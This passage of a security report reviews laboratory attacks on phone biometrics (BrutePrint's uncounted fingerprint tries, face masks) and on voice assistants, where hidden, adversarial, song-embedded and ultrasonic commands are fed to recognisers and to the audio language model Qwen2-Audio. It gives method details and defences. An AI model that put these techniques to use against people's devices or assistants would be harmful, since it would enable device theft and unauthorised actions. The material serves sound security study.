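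PrintListener, a 2024 study, inferred features of a fingerprint from the faint noise a finger makes when it swipes across a screen. These features are far from a full copy of the fingerprint, but they could help an attacker choose among MasterPrints and so make better use of a few tries. The attacker would need both the owner's phone and a recording of the owner's swiping, and a thief who steals phones from strangers is unlikely to have the recording.

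### BrutePrint and the uncounted tries

Chen and He's BrutePrint attack requires physical access to the switched-on phone for several hours, but no information about its owner. The attacker removes the back cover and connects a circuit board between the fingerprint sensor and the processor, where it can replace the sensor's images with others from a prepared collection. The equipment costs around 15 dollars. Because the attacker never shows the sensor a false finger, this isn't strictly a presentation attack.

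Guessing with strangers' prints takes tens of thousands of tries, so the attacker also has to get around the attempt limit. Chen and He found two flaws that allowed this. One was in how phones handle errors. A phone takes several images during each finger press and accepts the press if any of them matches. If a technical error interrupts the press, the phone cancels the try without counting it, so that a brief hardware fault doesn't lock out the owner. Chen and He could cause such an error after the phone had already compared some images, so failed tries weren't counted and they could keep guessing until an image matched and unlocked the phone.

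The other flaw affected phones that kept comparing fingerprints during a lockout. These phones stayed locked, but small differences in their behaviour revealed whether an image had matched. The attacker could note the matching image and submit it again once the lockout ended.

Chen and He tested six Android phones, two phones running Huawei's HarmonyOS and two iPhones with Touch ID. They reported that they could make unlimited attempts to unlock the Android and HarmonyOS phones, and 15 attempts instead of five on the iPhones. They could also replace the fingerprint images on every phone except the iPhones, because only Apple encrypted the data sent from the sensor to the processor.

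The ten extra tries on an iPhone therefore help only someone with a physical copy of the owner's finger. A copy that works once in 20 tries would succeed about 23 per cent of the time within five tries and about 54 per cent within 15. A random stranger's finger would almost never work, even with 15 tries.

### One phone measured, the others inferred

Press reports of BrutePrint featured two numbers from its abstract that come from different kinds of evidence, a 71 per cent acceptance rate and an unlocking time of 40 minutes. The 71 per cent comes from a test on one phone, a OnePlus 7 Pro. Chen and He had fingerprint images from another kind of sensor. The phone always rejected these images before matching, most likely through liveness detection, so they trained a neural network to convert them into the style of the phone's own sensor. After conversion, the phone rejected none of 1,000 images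 of non-matching fingers at that stage.

They then submitted 200 converted images that should match the enrolled finger, and 71 per cent of them unlocked the phone. This figure therefore measures how well the conversion preserved a fingerprint, not the chance of unlocking a stranger's phone. Chen and He had trained five versions of the network for different lengths of time, and 71 per cent was the best result. The other four versions scored between 44 and 66 per cent. When they instead used images from a second OnePlus 7 Pro, which needed no conversion, all the matching ones unlocked the phone.

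Chen and He calculated the 40-minute figure by estimating how long one try would take on six of the phones and putting the result into the guessing formula. With one enrolled finger, the average time to unlock a phone would range from 2.9 to 13.9 hours. With the maximum number of fingers enrolled, which is four or five depending on the phone, it would range from about 40 minutes on the fastest phone to 2.8 hours on the slowest. Most Android phones require the passcode after 72 hours, so a thief would have enough time even with the slower phones.

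In *InfinityGauntlet*, a later paper presented at the USENIX Security conference, Chen and different colleagues replaced part of the calculation with a measurement. They generated 200,000 artificial fingerprints and fed them into a OnePlus 7 Pro at three a second. They did this 12 times with one finger enrolled and 12 times with five, enrolling different fingers each time.

| Result | Phones | Basis |
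|---|---|---|
| 71% of matching images accepted after conversion | One OnePlus 7 Pro | Measured by Chen and He |
| 2.9 to 13.9 hours with one finger enrolled | Six phones | Calculated by Chen and He |
| 40 minutes to 2.8 hours with the maximum enrolled | Six phones | Calculated by Chen and He |
| 2.01 hours on average with one finger enrolled | One OnePlus 7 Pro | Measured by Chen and colleagues |
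| 0.44 hours (26 minutes) on average with five enrolled | One OnePlus 7 Pro | Measured by Chen and colleagues |

On average, about nine of the 200,000 prints unlocked the phone when it had one enrolled finger, and about 42 when it had five. The phone's counter recorded none of the failed tries. The two average times come from dividing the length of a run by the number of successes, so an individual attack could take much longer or shorter. If successes come at random, an attack that takes two hours on average has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in the first hour and a 95 per cent chance within six.

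The formula treats every owner as equally easy to match. If some owners were almost immune to strangers' prints, some runs should have produced few successes or none. With one finger enrolled, successes per run ranged from six to 15, about the spread that chance alone would produce. The experiment therefore gives no sign of unusually resistant owners, though twelve fingers are too few to rule them out.

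About 1 in 22,000 of the artificial prints matched a single enrolled finger, more than twice the accepted limit of 1 in 50,000 for false accepts. The phone's matching may have been weaker than its certification implied, or the artificial prints may have been more likely than real strangers' fingers to match by chance, because Chen and colleagues deliberately left out the distortions and shifts that a real press produces. The measured time of two hours was shorter than any that Chen and He had calculated for one finger.

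For the other phones, Chen and colleagues checked only whether the flaws existed and whether they could replace the images. They assumed that artificial prints would match as well as on the OnePlus, because the makers' matching algorithms are closely related. That is plausible, but they demonstrated the complete attack only on the OnePlus.

*InfinityGauntlet* also revised an earlier result for the Vivo X60 Pro, which Chen and He had listed among the phones with unlimited tries. It found that the uncounted errors raise the phone's limit only from 20 to 50. Fifty tries with random prints would open it well under 1 per cent of the time if the owner had enrolled one finger. The attacker could still make unlimited guesses during a lockout, but would have to wait for the owner to enter the passcode before using the print that matched. An Honor phone new to the study had a similar restriction. Eight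 of the 13 phones in the later paper were open to the full attack on the lock screen, and the three iPhones again allowed only extra tries.

### What the makers changed

Much of the trouble came from how a failed attempt was defined. An older version of Google's Android rules required a wait of at least 30 seconds after five "false trials", defined as captures of adequate quality that do not match an enrolled print. A phone could follow this rule without counting an attempt that ended in a technical error, even if it had already compared several images.

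Chen and He suggest that phones count these errors too. After a certain number, the phone would unlock only on an error-free try. The owner would hardly notice, because genuine errors are rare and the matching would be no stricter. They also recommend encrypting the link between the sensor and the processor, and making the phone behave identically whether or not a print matches. Chen and colleagues add that the count of failed tries should be kept in the protected part of the phone that already does the matching, where an attacker who controls the operating system can't reset it.

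The researchers say the makers responded quickly. The conference slides for *InfinityGauntlet* list Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, Vivo, OPPO, Motorola and Samsung as having confirmed the flaws, some of which the makers rated high or critical. In the paper, the researchers thank all of these makers except Motorola for fixing the flaws. Google tightened its rules on false trials after the researchers submitted their findings. Apple is not on the list of makers that confirmed a flaw.

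In *Android phones are vulnerable to fingerprint brute-force attacks* (2023), from the security company ESET, its specialist Thomas Uhlemann thought the danger less pressing than it sounded, because makers could now fix the flaw and attackers needed old hardware, old Android versions and physical access. Someone who has stolen the phone already has physical access. His point about age is stronger, but was not entirely right at the time. Chen and colleagues found an exploitable flaw in a Motorola phone launched in August 2022 with Android 12, and they say confidentiality agreements prevented them from naming other Android 12 phones with similar problems.

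Correcting the count of attempts stops the guessing even if the link stays unencrypted, because five replaced images are no more likely to match than five strangers' fingers. But an attacker with a good image of the owner's print needs only one attempt. If the link is unencrypted, that attacker could submit the image directly and skip the months of mould-making that delayed Rascagneres and Ventura. Liveness detection that checks the image for signs of artificial material would not help, because the attacker has not used any.

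### Masks, a printed head and closed eyes

Attacks on face unlocking have mostly used three-dimensional copies of the face, because a photograph lacks depth. In 2017, the Vietnamese security company Bkav showed a mask unlocking an iPhone X, the first phone with Face ID. Making such a mask requires detailed information about the shape of the owner's face, which the owner can provide much more easily than a thief can collect.

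Doubts about the demonstration centre on how the phone had learned its owner's face. When a face narrowly fails to match and someone then enters the passcode, Face ID adds data from that attempt to what it has stored about the owner. In principle, someone could therefore train the phone to accept a mask that almost matches by repeatedly showing it the mask and entering the passcode. Apple says the phone discards the added data after a limited number of matches, but one match would be enough for a short film.

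A thief without the passcode can't train a phone this way. To rule this out, a tester would have to erase the stored face, enrol the owner again in front of a witness and then show the phone the finished mask without entering the passcode in between. Fingerprint tests need the same precaution on phones that update their templates, as the Galaxy S10 did.

In 2018, Forbes tried to unlock phones with a 3D-printed model of a reporter's head. The model unlocked several Android phones but not the iPhone. The Android result fits what is known about ordinary front cameras, which cannot measure shape. The iPhone's depth map alone should not have exposed the model, because a printed head has roughly the right depth. The infrared image, the neural network that Apple trained to detect masks, or the check for open and attentive eyes may have exposed it, or the model may not have been accurate enough to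 match. One failed attempt is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In 2019, Tencent researchers attacked Face ID using the owner's real face instead of a copy. They put glasses with taped lenses on an unresponsive owner, and Face ID's attention check accepted the marks on the lenses as open eyes. Everything else that Face ID examined was genuine, including the shape of the face and the way skin appears in infrared.

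This attack requires the thief to be with the owner and put glasses on them without waking them. That is a severe restriction for most phone thieves, but a much smaller one if the owner is drugged, drunk or a very heavy sleeper. If the owner has turned off the phone's attention check, the thief wouldn't need the glasses.

The face experiments suggest that an ordinary camera offers little protection against a good three-dimensional copy of a face, while adding depth and infrared sensing stopped at least one such copy. This still matters for new phones because Apple has been testing face unlock with an ordinary camera on the iPhone Duo. For fingerprints, the type of sensor has mattered less than the software around it. Encryption stopped attackers from substituting fingerprint images on the iPhones, which had capacitive sensors, but the Android phones were vulnerable whether their sensors were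 capacitive, optical or ultrasonic.

Most of the phones in these experiments are now several generations old. A result from 2018 or 2020 shows what one sensor and its software accepted at the time, and later updates may have made the phone easier or harder to fool. Liveness detection is especially hard to judge from old tests, because manufacturers can retrain it without changing the sensor and seldom publish how it works.

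### From a laboratory to a thief

A single successful experiment shows that an attack is possible with certain resources, but not how much effort or money a thief would need. Rascagneres and Ventura spent months finding a mould of the right size, but once they had an accurate one, casting the false finger was easy. The BrutePrint board costs little and works with many phones, although each model needs its own connecting cable and someone has to work out how that model's sensor transmits images. Chen and colleagues released their designs to other researchers. Attacks of this kind take a lot of work to set up but little to repeat, so they suit an organised group with many phones of the same model better than a thief with one.

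Attacks that copy a finger or face are harder to use against many people, because the attacker must make a new copy for each phone's owner. For this reason, Rascagneres and Ventura thought fingerprints good enough to protect an ordinary person who loses a phone, but advised anyone a well-funded attacker might target to rely on a strong password.

Laboratory success rates can't be used to estimate how often thieves unlock stolen phones. Researchers pick phones they expect to be interesting, enrol their own fingers, know which finger to copy and can enter the passcode whenever the phone locks them out. They keep trying until a copy works, then measure the best one. A thief may have a locked phone with a few smudges on its screen and not know whose finger made them. To estimate how often thieves succeed under those conditions, researchers would need to know how many try, which laboratory experiments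 can't measure.

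## Laboratory attacks with audible sound and video on voice assistants

An attacker can give a voice assistant a command from any loudspeaker within range of its microphone, whereas attacking a phone's fingerprint sensor requires holding the phone. The simplest attack is to play a recording of the spoken command, but anyone in the room will understand it, so researchers have looked for sounds that an assistant treats as a command while people hear only noise or music.

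A speech recogniser can detect words in a sound that people don't hear as speech, because recognisers and people rely on different parts of the signal. A recogniser typically cuts sound into slices of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each slice to a few numbers that describe its main frequencies. Many different sounds give nearly the same numbers, and some of them don't sound like speech to a person.

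### Commands disguised as noise

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) converted spoken commands into numbers of this kind and then back into sound. The new sound kept most of what a recogniser uses but lost much of what people rely on. The researchers didn't know how Google's recogniser worked, so they adjusted each sound by trial and error until they could no longer understand it but the recogniser still transcribed it.

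The researchers played the resulting sounds to two phones running Google Now, an earlier Google assistant, from loudspeakers about three metres away in a conference room. Other loudspeakers played background noise, such as the sounds of a shopping mall or a casino. Separately, paid online workers tried to transcribe the sounds. They could replay them and earned a bonus for correct answers, so they probably understood more than someone who hears a sound once at home.

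| Command | Phones recognised plain version | Phones recognised disguised version | People understood plain version | People understood disguised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

When commands were 15 decibels louder than the background, the phones recognised an average of 85 per cent of the plain ones and 60 per cent of the disguised ones. They recognised nothing from more than 3.5 metres away, or when the command was less than 5 decibels louder than the background. With little noise, they often recognised at least 80 per cent of the disguised commands.

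People understood the disguised version of "Call 911" slightly more often than the plain one, although the researchers had thought it unintelligible. They suggest that an attacker could avoid this mistake by first testing several versions on other listeners.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose workings they knew completely. They computed audio that Sphinx would recognise as the right sequence of speech sounds, and made each speech sound as short as possible because Sphinx recognises very short ones much better than people do. Of 377 attempts by listeners to transcribe these commands, only one captured the meaning. When the researchers placed a disguised command between two ordinary spoken phrases, only 24 per cent of listeners tried to transcribe it.

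Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 plays, but the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a room with almost no background noise. Calculating that sound took 32 hours because the computer had to play it repeatedly and correct for the loudspeaker's distortion. The attacker could then reuse it on that loudspeaker indefinitely.

### Calculating a change to an ordinary recording

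Noise like this may make a listener suspicious even if they don't understand it. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, instead started with an existing recording and calculated a small change that made a recogniser transcribe it as a sentence of their choice. Let *x* be the recording, *t* the attacker's sentence and *δ* the change, which is a list of numbers to add to the recording, one for each of its 16,000 samples per second. The method looks for the *δ* that minimises

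|*δ*|² + *c* · ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *t*)

while keeping the loudness of *δ*, relative to *x*, below a limit *τ*.

The first term is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *δ*, so it grows as the change gets larger. The function ℓ is the recogniser's loss, which measures how far it is from transcribing the altered recording *x* + *δ* as *t*. A larger constant *c* puts more weight on getting the sentence right and less on keeping the change quiet.

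Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. For each of 50 slices per second, DeepSpeech gives a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank. It then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many sequences lead to the same sentence, and adding up their probabilities gives the probability of the sentence as a whole. The loss is

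ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *t*) = −log Pr(*t* | *x* + *δ*)

It is close to zero when DeepSpeech is almost certain that the altered recording says *t*, and it rises as *t* becomes less likely.

Because Carlini and Wagner knew all of DeepSpeech's parameters, they could calculate how each number in *δ* affected the total. They adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the total and repeated this up to 5,000 times. Once they had a change that worked, they lowered *τ* and looked for a quieter one. They needed to repeat the adjustment because the fast gradient sign method, which makes a single calculated change, could garble a transcription but not produce a chosen sentence.

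For each of 100 recordings, the researchers tried to produce ten different wrong transcriptions. Every attempt succeeded, counting only exact matches. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about a thirty-fifth as high. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The method also worked on clips of classical music, but the added sound had to be louder, on average only 20 decibels below the music.

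None of the altered recordings still worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Even a little random noise added to the file spoiled them. Carlini and Wagner could make changes that survived added noise if they allowed the changes to be about 10 decibels louder, and changes that survived MP3 compression if they allowed about 15 decibels. They expected later researchers to find changes that would also work through the air.

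### Hiding below the threshold of hearing

Making *δ* small is only a rough way to make it inaudible. A loud tone raises the threshold of hearing at nearby frequencies, so a listener can miss a fairly strong sound at those frequencies but notice a weaker one at others. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to select which parts of a recording to discard. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same hearing thresholds to decide where to put the attacker's changes.

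Researchers attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser popular with researchers, and succeeded in up to 98 per cent of cases. Altering a ten-second recording took less than two minutes. Listeners transcribed the original words as accurately as before, and none of them heard the hidden ones. But the researchers fed the files directly into Kaldi, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on recordings played aloud in a room.

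Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, also used masking and made a recogniser transcribe any full sentence they chose. They also produced changes to the audio that still worked after realistic distortions, though they simulated the room on a computer.

### Songs played across a room

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs and played them through loudspeakers to attack Kaldi, a speech recognition system whose parameters they knew. They chose songs because people play music everywhere and rarely listen closely for faults in it. To make the attack work in a real room, they added random noise while calculating the changes to each song, so that the changes had to work despite the noise.

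The researchers knew of no commercial assistant built on Kaldi, so as a substitute they recorded the songs with an iPhone 6S and passed the recordings to Kaldi on a computer. Schönherr and colleagues partly took apart the software of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi. But Amazon could have trained its own models for it, so success against a public Kaldi model would not show that an Echo is vulnerable.

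With the loudspeaker 1.5 metres from the iPhone, success rates ranged from 60 to 96 per cent across two commands and three loudspeakers. Yuan and colleagues define the success rate as the share of a command's words that Kaldi gets right, not the share of plays in which it gets the whole command right. The difference matters because one of the commands was to call a nine-digit number, and with one wrong digit the phone would call somebody else.

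The changes had to be much louder for the songs to work when played in a room. The change had less than 4 per cent of the song's power in songs fed directly to Kaldi as files, but about 70 per cent in songs made for loudspeakers. Yuan and colleagues asked 204 people to listen to the songs, and about 65 per cent noticed something abnormal in the loudspeaker versions. Most of those who heard noise blamed the loudspeaker or a poor radio signal, and nobody identified any word of the hidden commands.

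The songs also fooled software whose workings the researchers did not know. The researchers played some of them to phones running iFLYTEK Input, a Chinese voice-typing program, which always transcribed "open the door" and "good night" but never "airplane mode on". The program only types what it recognises and does not carry out commands. None of the songs fooled DeepSpeech, another speech recogniser, so sounds made for one recogniser don't necessarily work on another.

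To test whether such a song could spread, Yuan and colleagues made it into a YouTube video and played the video through a loudspeaker. The phone recognised the command from up to half a metre away. They also transmitted a song over FM, and phones recognised the command from an ordinary radio. An attacker could therefore reach many homes without going near them, but the phone or smart speaker in each home would have to be close to the radio or television.

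### Commercial assistants

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked the commercial assistants on a Google Home Mini, an Amazon Echo, and phones running the Google Assistant and Microsoft Cortana apps. The companies kept their recognisers' parameters secret, so the researchers couldn't calculate the change to the audio directly, as Carlini and Wagner had. But most of the companies sold transcription services to developers, and the researchers assumed that the assistants used the same or similar recognisers.

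The researchers sent about 1,500 recordings to each service and used the answers to train an imitation of it. Then they looked for sounds that fooled both this imitation and a more advanced Kaldi model, expecting that such sounds would probably fool the real assistant too. Both models were necessary, since an imitation trained on about 5,100 recordings but used alone produced a working sound for only one of four test commands on Google's service and for none on Google Home.

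For an attack of this kind, 1,500 queries is a small number. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) compares it with the roughly 300,000 used by an earlier attack, which succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time. A company would find 1,500 queries much harder to distinguish from ordinary use of its service.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues found a working sound for 39 of 40 commands on the four assistants. They also played ten more commands to a phone that recorded them for IBM's transcription service, and all ten worked. Together these results give the 98 per cent in the paper's abstract. However, a sound counted as working if the assistant carried out its command at least twice in up to 30 plays. About three-quarters of the commands worked in more than a third of plays.

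An attacker can make up for low reliability by repeating the command. If a sound works one time in three and the plays are independent, three plays give about a 70 per cent chance that at least one works. A sound that only just meets the researchers' standard, with two successes in 30, has about a 19 per cent chance of working at least once over three plays. Broadcast to thousands of homes, such a sound would still trigger many assistants.

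Distance is a greater limitation. The researchers turned off a light through the Echo from two metres away, but Cortana accepted a command from only half a metre away. They played the songs at 65 to 75 decibels, about as loud as conversation or music in a living room. The disguised noise used in 2016 reached 88 decibels at the phones, loud enough for anyone nearby to notice, even without understanding it.

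The attack also worked on Siri in January 2019 for all seven commands the researchers tried, though without a hidden wake phrase. By July, the same sounds no longer worked. An update can therefore disable existing sounds, but the researchers could look for new ones with the same method. The results for the other assistants are also from 2019, and Google has since begun replacing Google Assistant with Gemini.

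### What hiding a command gains

If nobody is home, the attacker doesn't need to disguise the command. Chen, Yuan and colleagues compared their hidden commands with the same commands in plain computer-generated speech, both alone and mixed into a song. They adjusted the song's loudness so that the mixed version worked about as often as the hidden command. The table combines the results of two commands for each assistant, with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres away.

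| Assistant | Plain speech worked | Hidden command worked | Speech mixed into song worked | Listeners who understood the mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 37% |
| Google Home | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 61% |
| Microsoft Cortana | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 31% |
| Amazon Echo | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 41% |

Plain speech worked every time, while the hidden commands worked in 46 of 80 plays. So in an empty room, hiding the command takes more effort and makes the attack less reliable. The attacker could also play plain speech at a higher volume.

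People in the room are less likely to understand the hidden command than speech mixed into a song. On first hearing, no listener recognised more than half of the hidden command's words, while 43 per cent of listeners recognised more than half of the words mixed into a song. After a second hearing, the figures were 1.4 per cent and 65 per cent. However, only 17.5 per cent of listeners took the music for an ordinary song. Two-thirds heard noise in it, and 16 per cent thought somebody was talking.

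These tests also depend on listeners not knowing the command in advance. The *Devil's Whisper* project website warns that the hidden words become easier to hear once someone has read them. Anyone who reads the captions before playing the demonstrations will probably think the commands are badly hidden.

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a spoken reply from the assistant would reveal the attack. Hiding a command is therefore most useful when somebody is present and the result is easy to miss or mistake for a fault. Chen, Yuan and colleagues suggest that a song on the radio could change the destination in a driver's navigation app. The driver might notice the new route without connecting it with the song.

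### Assistants built on audio language models

The attacks described so far targeted recognisers that turn speech into text. An audio language model instead takes sound directly as input and generates a response, so an attacker can aim for a particular response rather than a particular transcription. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2-Audio, whose parameters are public. The only limit on the noise was its loudness in the file, because it did not have to be added to a song or a voice.

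The researchers used three target texts: "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" and "Hey Qwen, send money to X". Two or four seconds of noise fed directly into the model made it produce the exact target text every time. The researchers then played noise through a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

Noise calculated without allowing for how a room changes sound never worked this way. The researchers therefore varied the sound at random while calculating it, by shifting it in time, adding other noise and removing bands of frequencies. Without removing bands, the other two changes still gave no successes, but all three together gave a success rate of 100 per cent.

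That rate comes from ten responses to the recorded sound, each generated with different random choices by the model. It measures how consistently the model responded, but not how well the attack would work in other rooms, at other distances or through other loudspeakers. The loudness limit applied only to the file, so an attacker can still turn up the loudspeaker.

The test also did not connect Qwen2-Audio to a calendar. The model only produced the words "delete my calendar events" as text. Whether a real assistant would act on such text depends on how its software turns the model's output into actions. Sadasivan and colleagues call their test basic and say that it leaves out wake-word detection and password checks for payments. They tested no commercial product, so their study does not show that Alexa+, Gemini or Siri AI is vulnerable.

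The models behind those assistants are not public, which makes the calculation harder. *Devil's Whisper* showed that the recognisers of 2019 could be fooled even though their models were secret, but Sadasivan and colleagues did not test their noise on other models. They only changed the instructions given to Qwen2-Audio, telling it to act as a voice assistant and ignore background noise, and it still produced "Hey Qwen" every time.

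A separate wake-word detector, such as the one Apple describes for Siri, would be a further obstacle, because noise calculated to fool the language model wouldn't necessarily fool the detector. The attacker wouldn't need to fool the detector during the few seconds after a reply when Google's Continued Conversation keeps the microphone active, but would have to time the sound to play in those seconds or play it long enough to overlap them.

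Noise can also stop a model from understanding its user. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence. Sadasivan and colleagues later added the same calculated noise to each of 2,000 speech recordings. Qwen2-Audio's transcriptions then differed from those of the clean recordings by about 55 words in every 100, compared with 21 for random noise of similar loudness. An attacker could use such noise to make an assistant unreliable, but not to choose what it does.

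### Pictures

In the YouTube test of *CommanderSong*, the command was in the video's soundtrack and the picture played no part. The same is true of every other attack described here. A speaker with microphones but no camera cannot respond to a picture on a television, however the attacker alters it.

Sadasivan and colleagues review experiments in which models that accept images produced harmful text after researchers gave them altered images or images containing written instructions. The researchers passed each image directly to a model that was already processing a request, so the experiments show that an image can change a response, but not that an image on a screen can wake an assistant or make it act.

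The distinction matters more for assistants that can process images. Siri AI can read the phone's screen, so a malicious picture there might influence a request the owner has already started. To show that a picture alone can trigger an assistant, an experiment would need to play video without sound to an assistant that monitors a camera or screen without being asked.

### Degrading the sound and detecting hidden commands

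Hidden commands depend on fine details of the signal, so slightly degrading the sound before recognition can make them unrecognisable while leaving ordinary speech understandable. When Carlini and colleagues discarded a random 8 per cent of each recording's samples, Google's recogniser got 27 per cent of the hidden commands right, down from 42 per cent, while its accuracy on plain speech fell by only about one percentage point. Discarding 20 per cent reduced accuracy on hidden commands to 7 per cent, but lowered accuracy on plain speech by about 14 percentage points, which the researchers thought was too much.

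Yuan and colleagues compared the transcriptions of a sound and a damaged copy, and treated any difference as a sign of attack. Adding noise to the copy exposed the songs meant for direct input, but not those meant for loudspeakers, which the researchers had made resistant to noise. Reducing the copy's sampling rate to 70 per cent of the original worked better. The hidden command survived in only 8 per cent of the loudspeaker songs and none of the others, while the recogniser still understood 91 per cent of ordinary commands.

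Sadasivan and colleagues also stopped their attack by changing the sampling rate. Passing the recorded noise through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound, stopped the attack at every setting they tried. But they had not designed the noise to withstand any of these defences. They warn that an attacker who knows about a defence can account for it when calculating the noise, just as they had accounted for random shifts in time.

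Another option is to train a classifier to recognise hidden commands. Carlini and colleagues built one that detected 99.8 per cent of hidden commands of the kind used in its training and wrongly rejected about two in 1,000 ordinary commands. It detected only 69 per cent of the commands they had calculated for Sphinx, which were not in its training data. A classifier trained on known attacks may therefore miss many new ones.

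None of these defences works against plain speech, because it passes through a filter just as the owner's voice does and contains nothing hidden to detect.

### Checking the speaker and the source of the sound

Voice match does help against plain speech, since it could reject an actor or a computer-generated voice whatever the words. It would also reject many hidden commands, unless the attacker made them resemble the owner's voice. Carlini and colleagues doubted that it would stop a determined attacker. They cited researchers who had imitated President George W. Bush's voice using as little as ten minutes of his speech. An attacker with a recording of the owner saying the right words would not need to imitate the voice.

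They left open whether a command could be both hidden from people and close enough to the owner's voice. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on both kinds of system. They aimed for sounds that would work without knowledge of a specific model and would not depend on a particular microphone and loudspeaker. According to Chen, Yuan and colleagues, Abdullah's team altered audio in ways that barely changed the numbers extracted from it. If a voice match relies on similar numbers, an altered recording of the owner could still match while sounding like noise to people.

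Voice match could still make broadcasts much less dangerous. An attacker can obtain one person's voice from a video or a phone call, but a single soundtrack cannot match the owner in every home, so the attacker has to target people individually. Voice match protects a household only if someone turns it on and the assistant applies it to every request. Carlini and colleagues expected some owners to turn it off after it wrongly rejected them, and Google's Continued Conversation also works for guests.

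A check for loudspeaker sound would also address recordings and imitations of the owner, because an attacker has to play them through a loudspeaker. Carlini and colleagues found that their loudspeaker could not reproduce sudden spikes and that its output differed significantly from the original file. But their classifier did not test whether a loudspeaker can be told from a living person. It learned to distinguish disguised commands from ordinary speech, and its examples of ordinary speech were also recordings.

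A loudspeaker detector would need a threshold too, and a strict one could reject owners in noisy or echoing rooms. It could also shut out people who rely on a device to speak for them. Attackers would have reason to use better loudspeakers, or to correct for the distortion in advance as Carlini and colleagues did for Sphinx.

### Asking before acting

An assistant can also limit the damage from a command it has wrongly accepted. The simplest measure is to notify the owner with a tone, a light or a vibration. Carlini and colleagues found that it would be very hard for an attacker to cancel out a tone with an opposing sound. But people may get used to the signal and ignore it. A notification also comes too late if the owner can't undo the action, and it is useless if nobody is in the room.

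Asking for confirmation first avoids that problem. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* argues that an extra ten seconds to confirm a voice command is easily acceptable. But a spoken "yes" offers little protection, because the attacker can add one to the soundtrack after a suitable pause. Carlini and colleagues considered making the user repeat random digits from a distorted recording, but Google's speech recognition correctly transcribed more than two-thirds of the recordings they tried from one widely used system.

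Confirmation is stronger when it doesn't use sound. If the assistant requires a tap or a passcode on the owner's phone before it opens a door or sends money, an attacker can't supply it with a hidden command or even a perfect copy of the owner's voice. Requiring this for every request would defeat the purpose of a voice assistant, so designers would have to decide which actions are risky enough to need it. That choice becomes harder as assistants gain access to messages. An attacker outside a window could hear the assistant read a message aloud, and the message might contain a door code.

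## Laboratory attacks with ultrasound, light and the assistant's own speaker

The hidden commands described so far work because a speech recogniser mistakes noise or music for words. An attacker can instead exploit the microphone, which picks up ultrasound or laser light and turns it into an ordinary spoken command. The recogniser transcribes the command correctly, although nobody in the room has heard it. In another kind of attack, a smart speaker plays a command aloud and then carries it out, without recognising the sound as its own. People nearby can hear this command.

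Training a recogniser to resist hidden commands doesn't help here, because the recogniser is transcribing the command correctly. A more accurate one may even help the attacker, since it transcribes faint or slightly distorted speech more reliably.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

People can hear sounds up to about 20,000 vibrations per second, and ultrasound lies above that. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used it to carry spoken commands. Ideally, a microphone's electrical output would be exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. Real microphones deviate slightly, and Zhang and colleagues model this with a squared term:

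output = *A* · *s*(*t*) + *B* · *s*(*t*)²

Here *s*(*t*) is the incoming sound, *A* is the normal amplification and *B* is the strength of the squared term. Let *m*(*t*) be the waveform of the spoken command. The attacker plays

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(*ωt*)

This is an ultrasonic tone, with its pitch set by *ω*, whose strength rises and falls with the command. All its frequencies lie close to that of the tone, so people hear nothing. Because cos²(*ωt*) = ½ + ½ cos(2*ωt*), the squared term becomes

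*B*(½ + *m*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)²/2) + *B*(½ + *m*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)²/2) cos(2*ωt*)

The second part lies around twice the original ultrasonic frequency. The device filters it out, along with the normal term *A* · *s*(*t*), which is also ultrasonic. This leaves *B*(½ + *m*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)²/2). The ½ is constant and makes no sound, *m*(*t*) is the command, and *m*(*t*)²/2 is distortion. If the attacker halves *m*(*t*), the distortion falls to a quarter, but the command is also harder to pick out from background noise.

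The filter meant to remove ultrasound comes after the microphone and its amplifier. By the time the signal reaches the filter, the command is already at audible frequencies, so it passes through like any other speech.

### From two centimetres to a few metres

Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, on 16 models of phones, computers, smart speakers and other devices. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every word. Nearly all the devices accepted silent commands. The researchers made an iPhone start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode, played music on an Amazon Echo and manipulated an Audi's navigation system.

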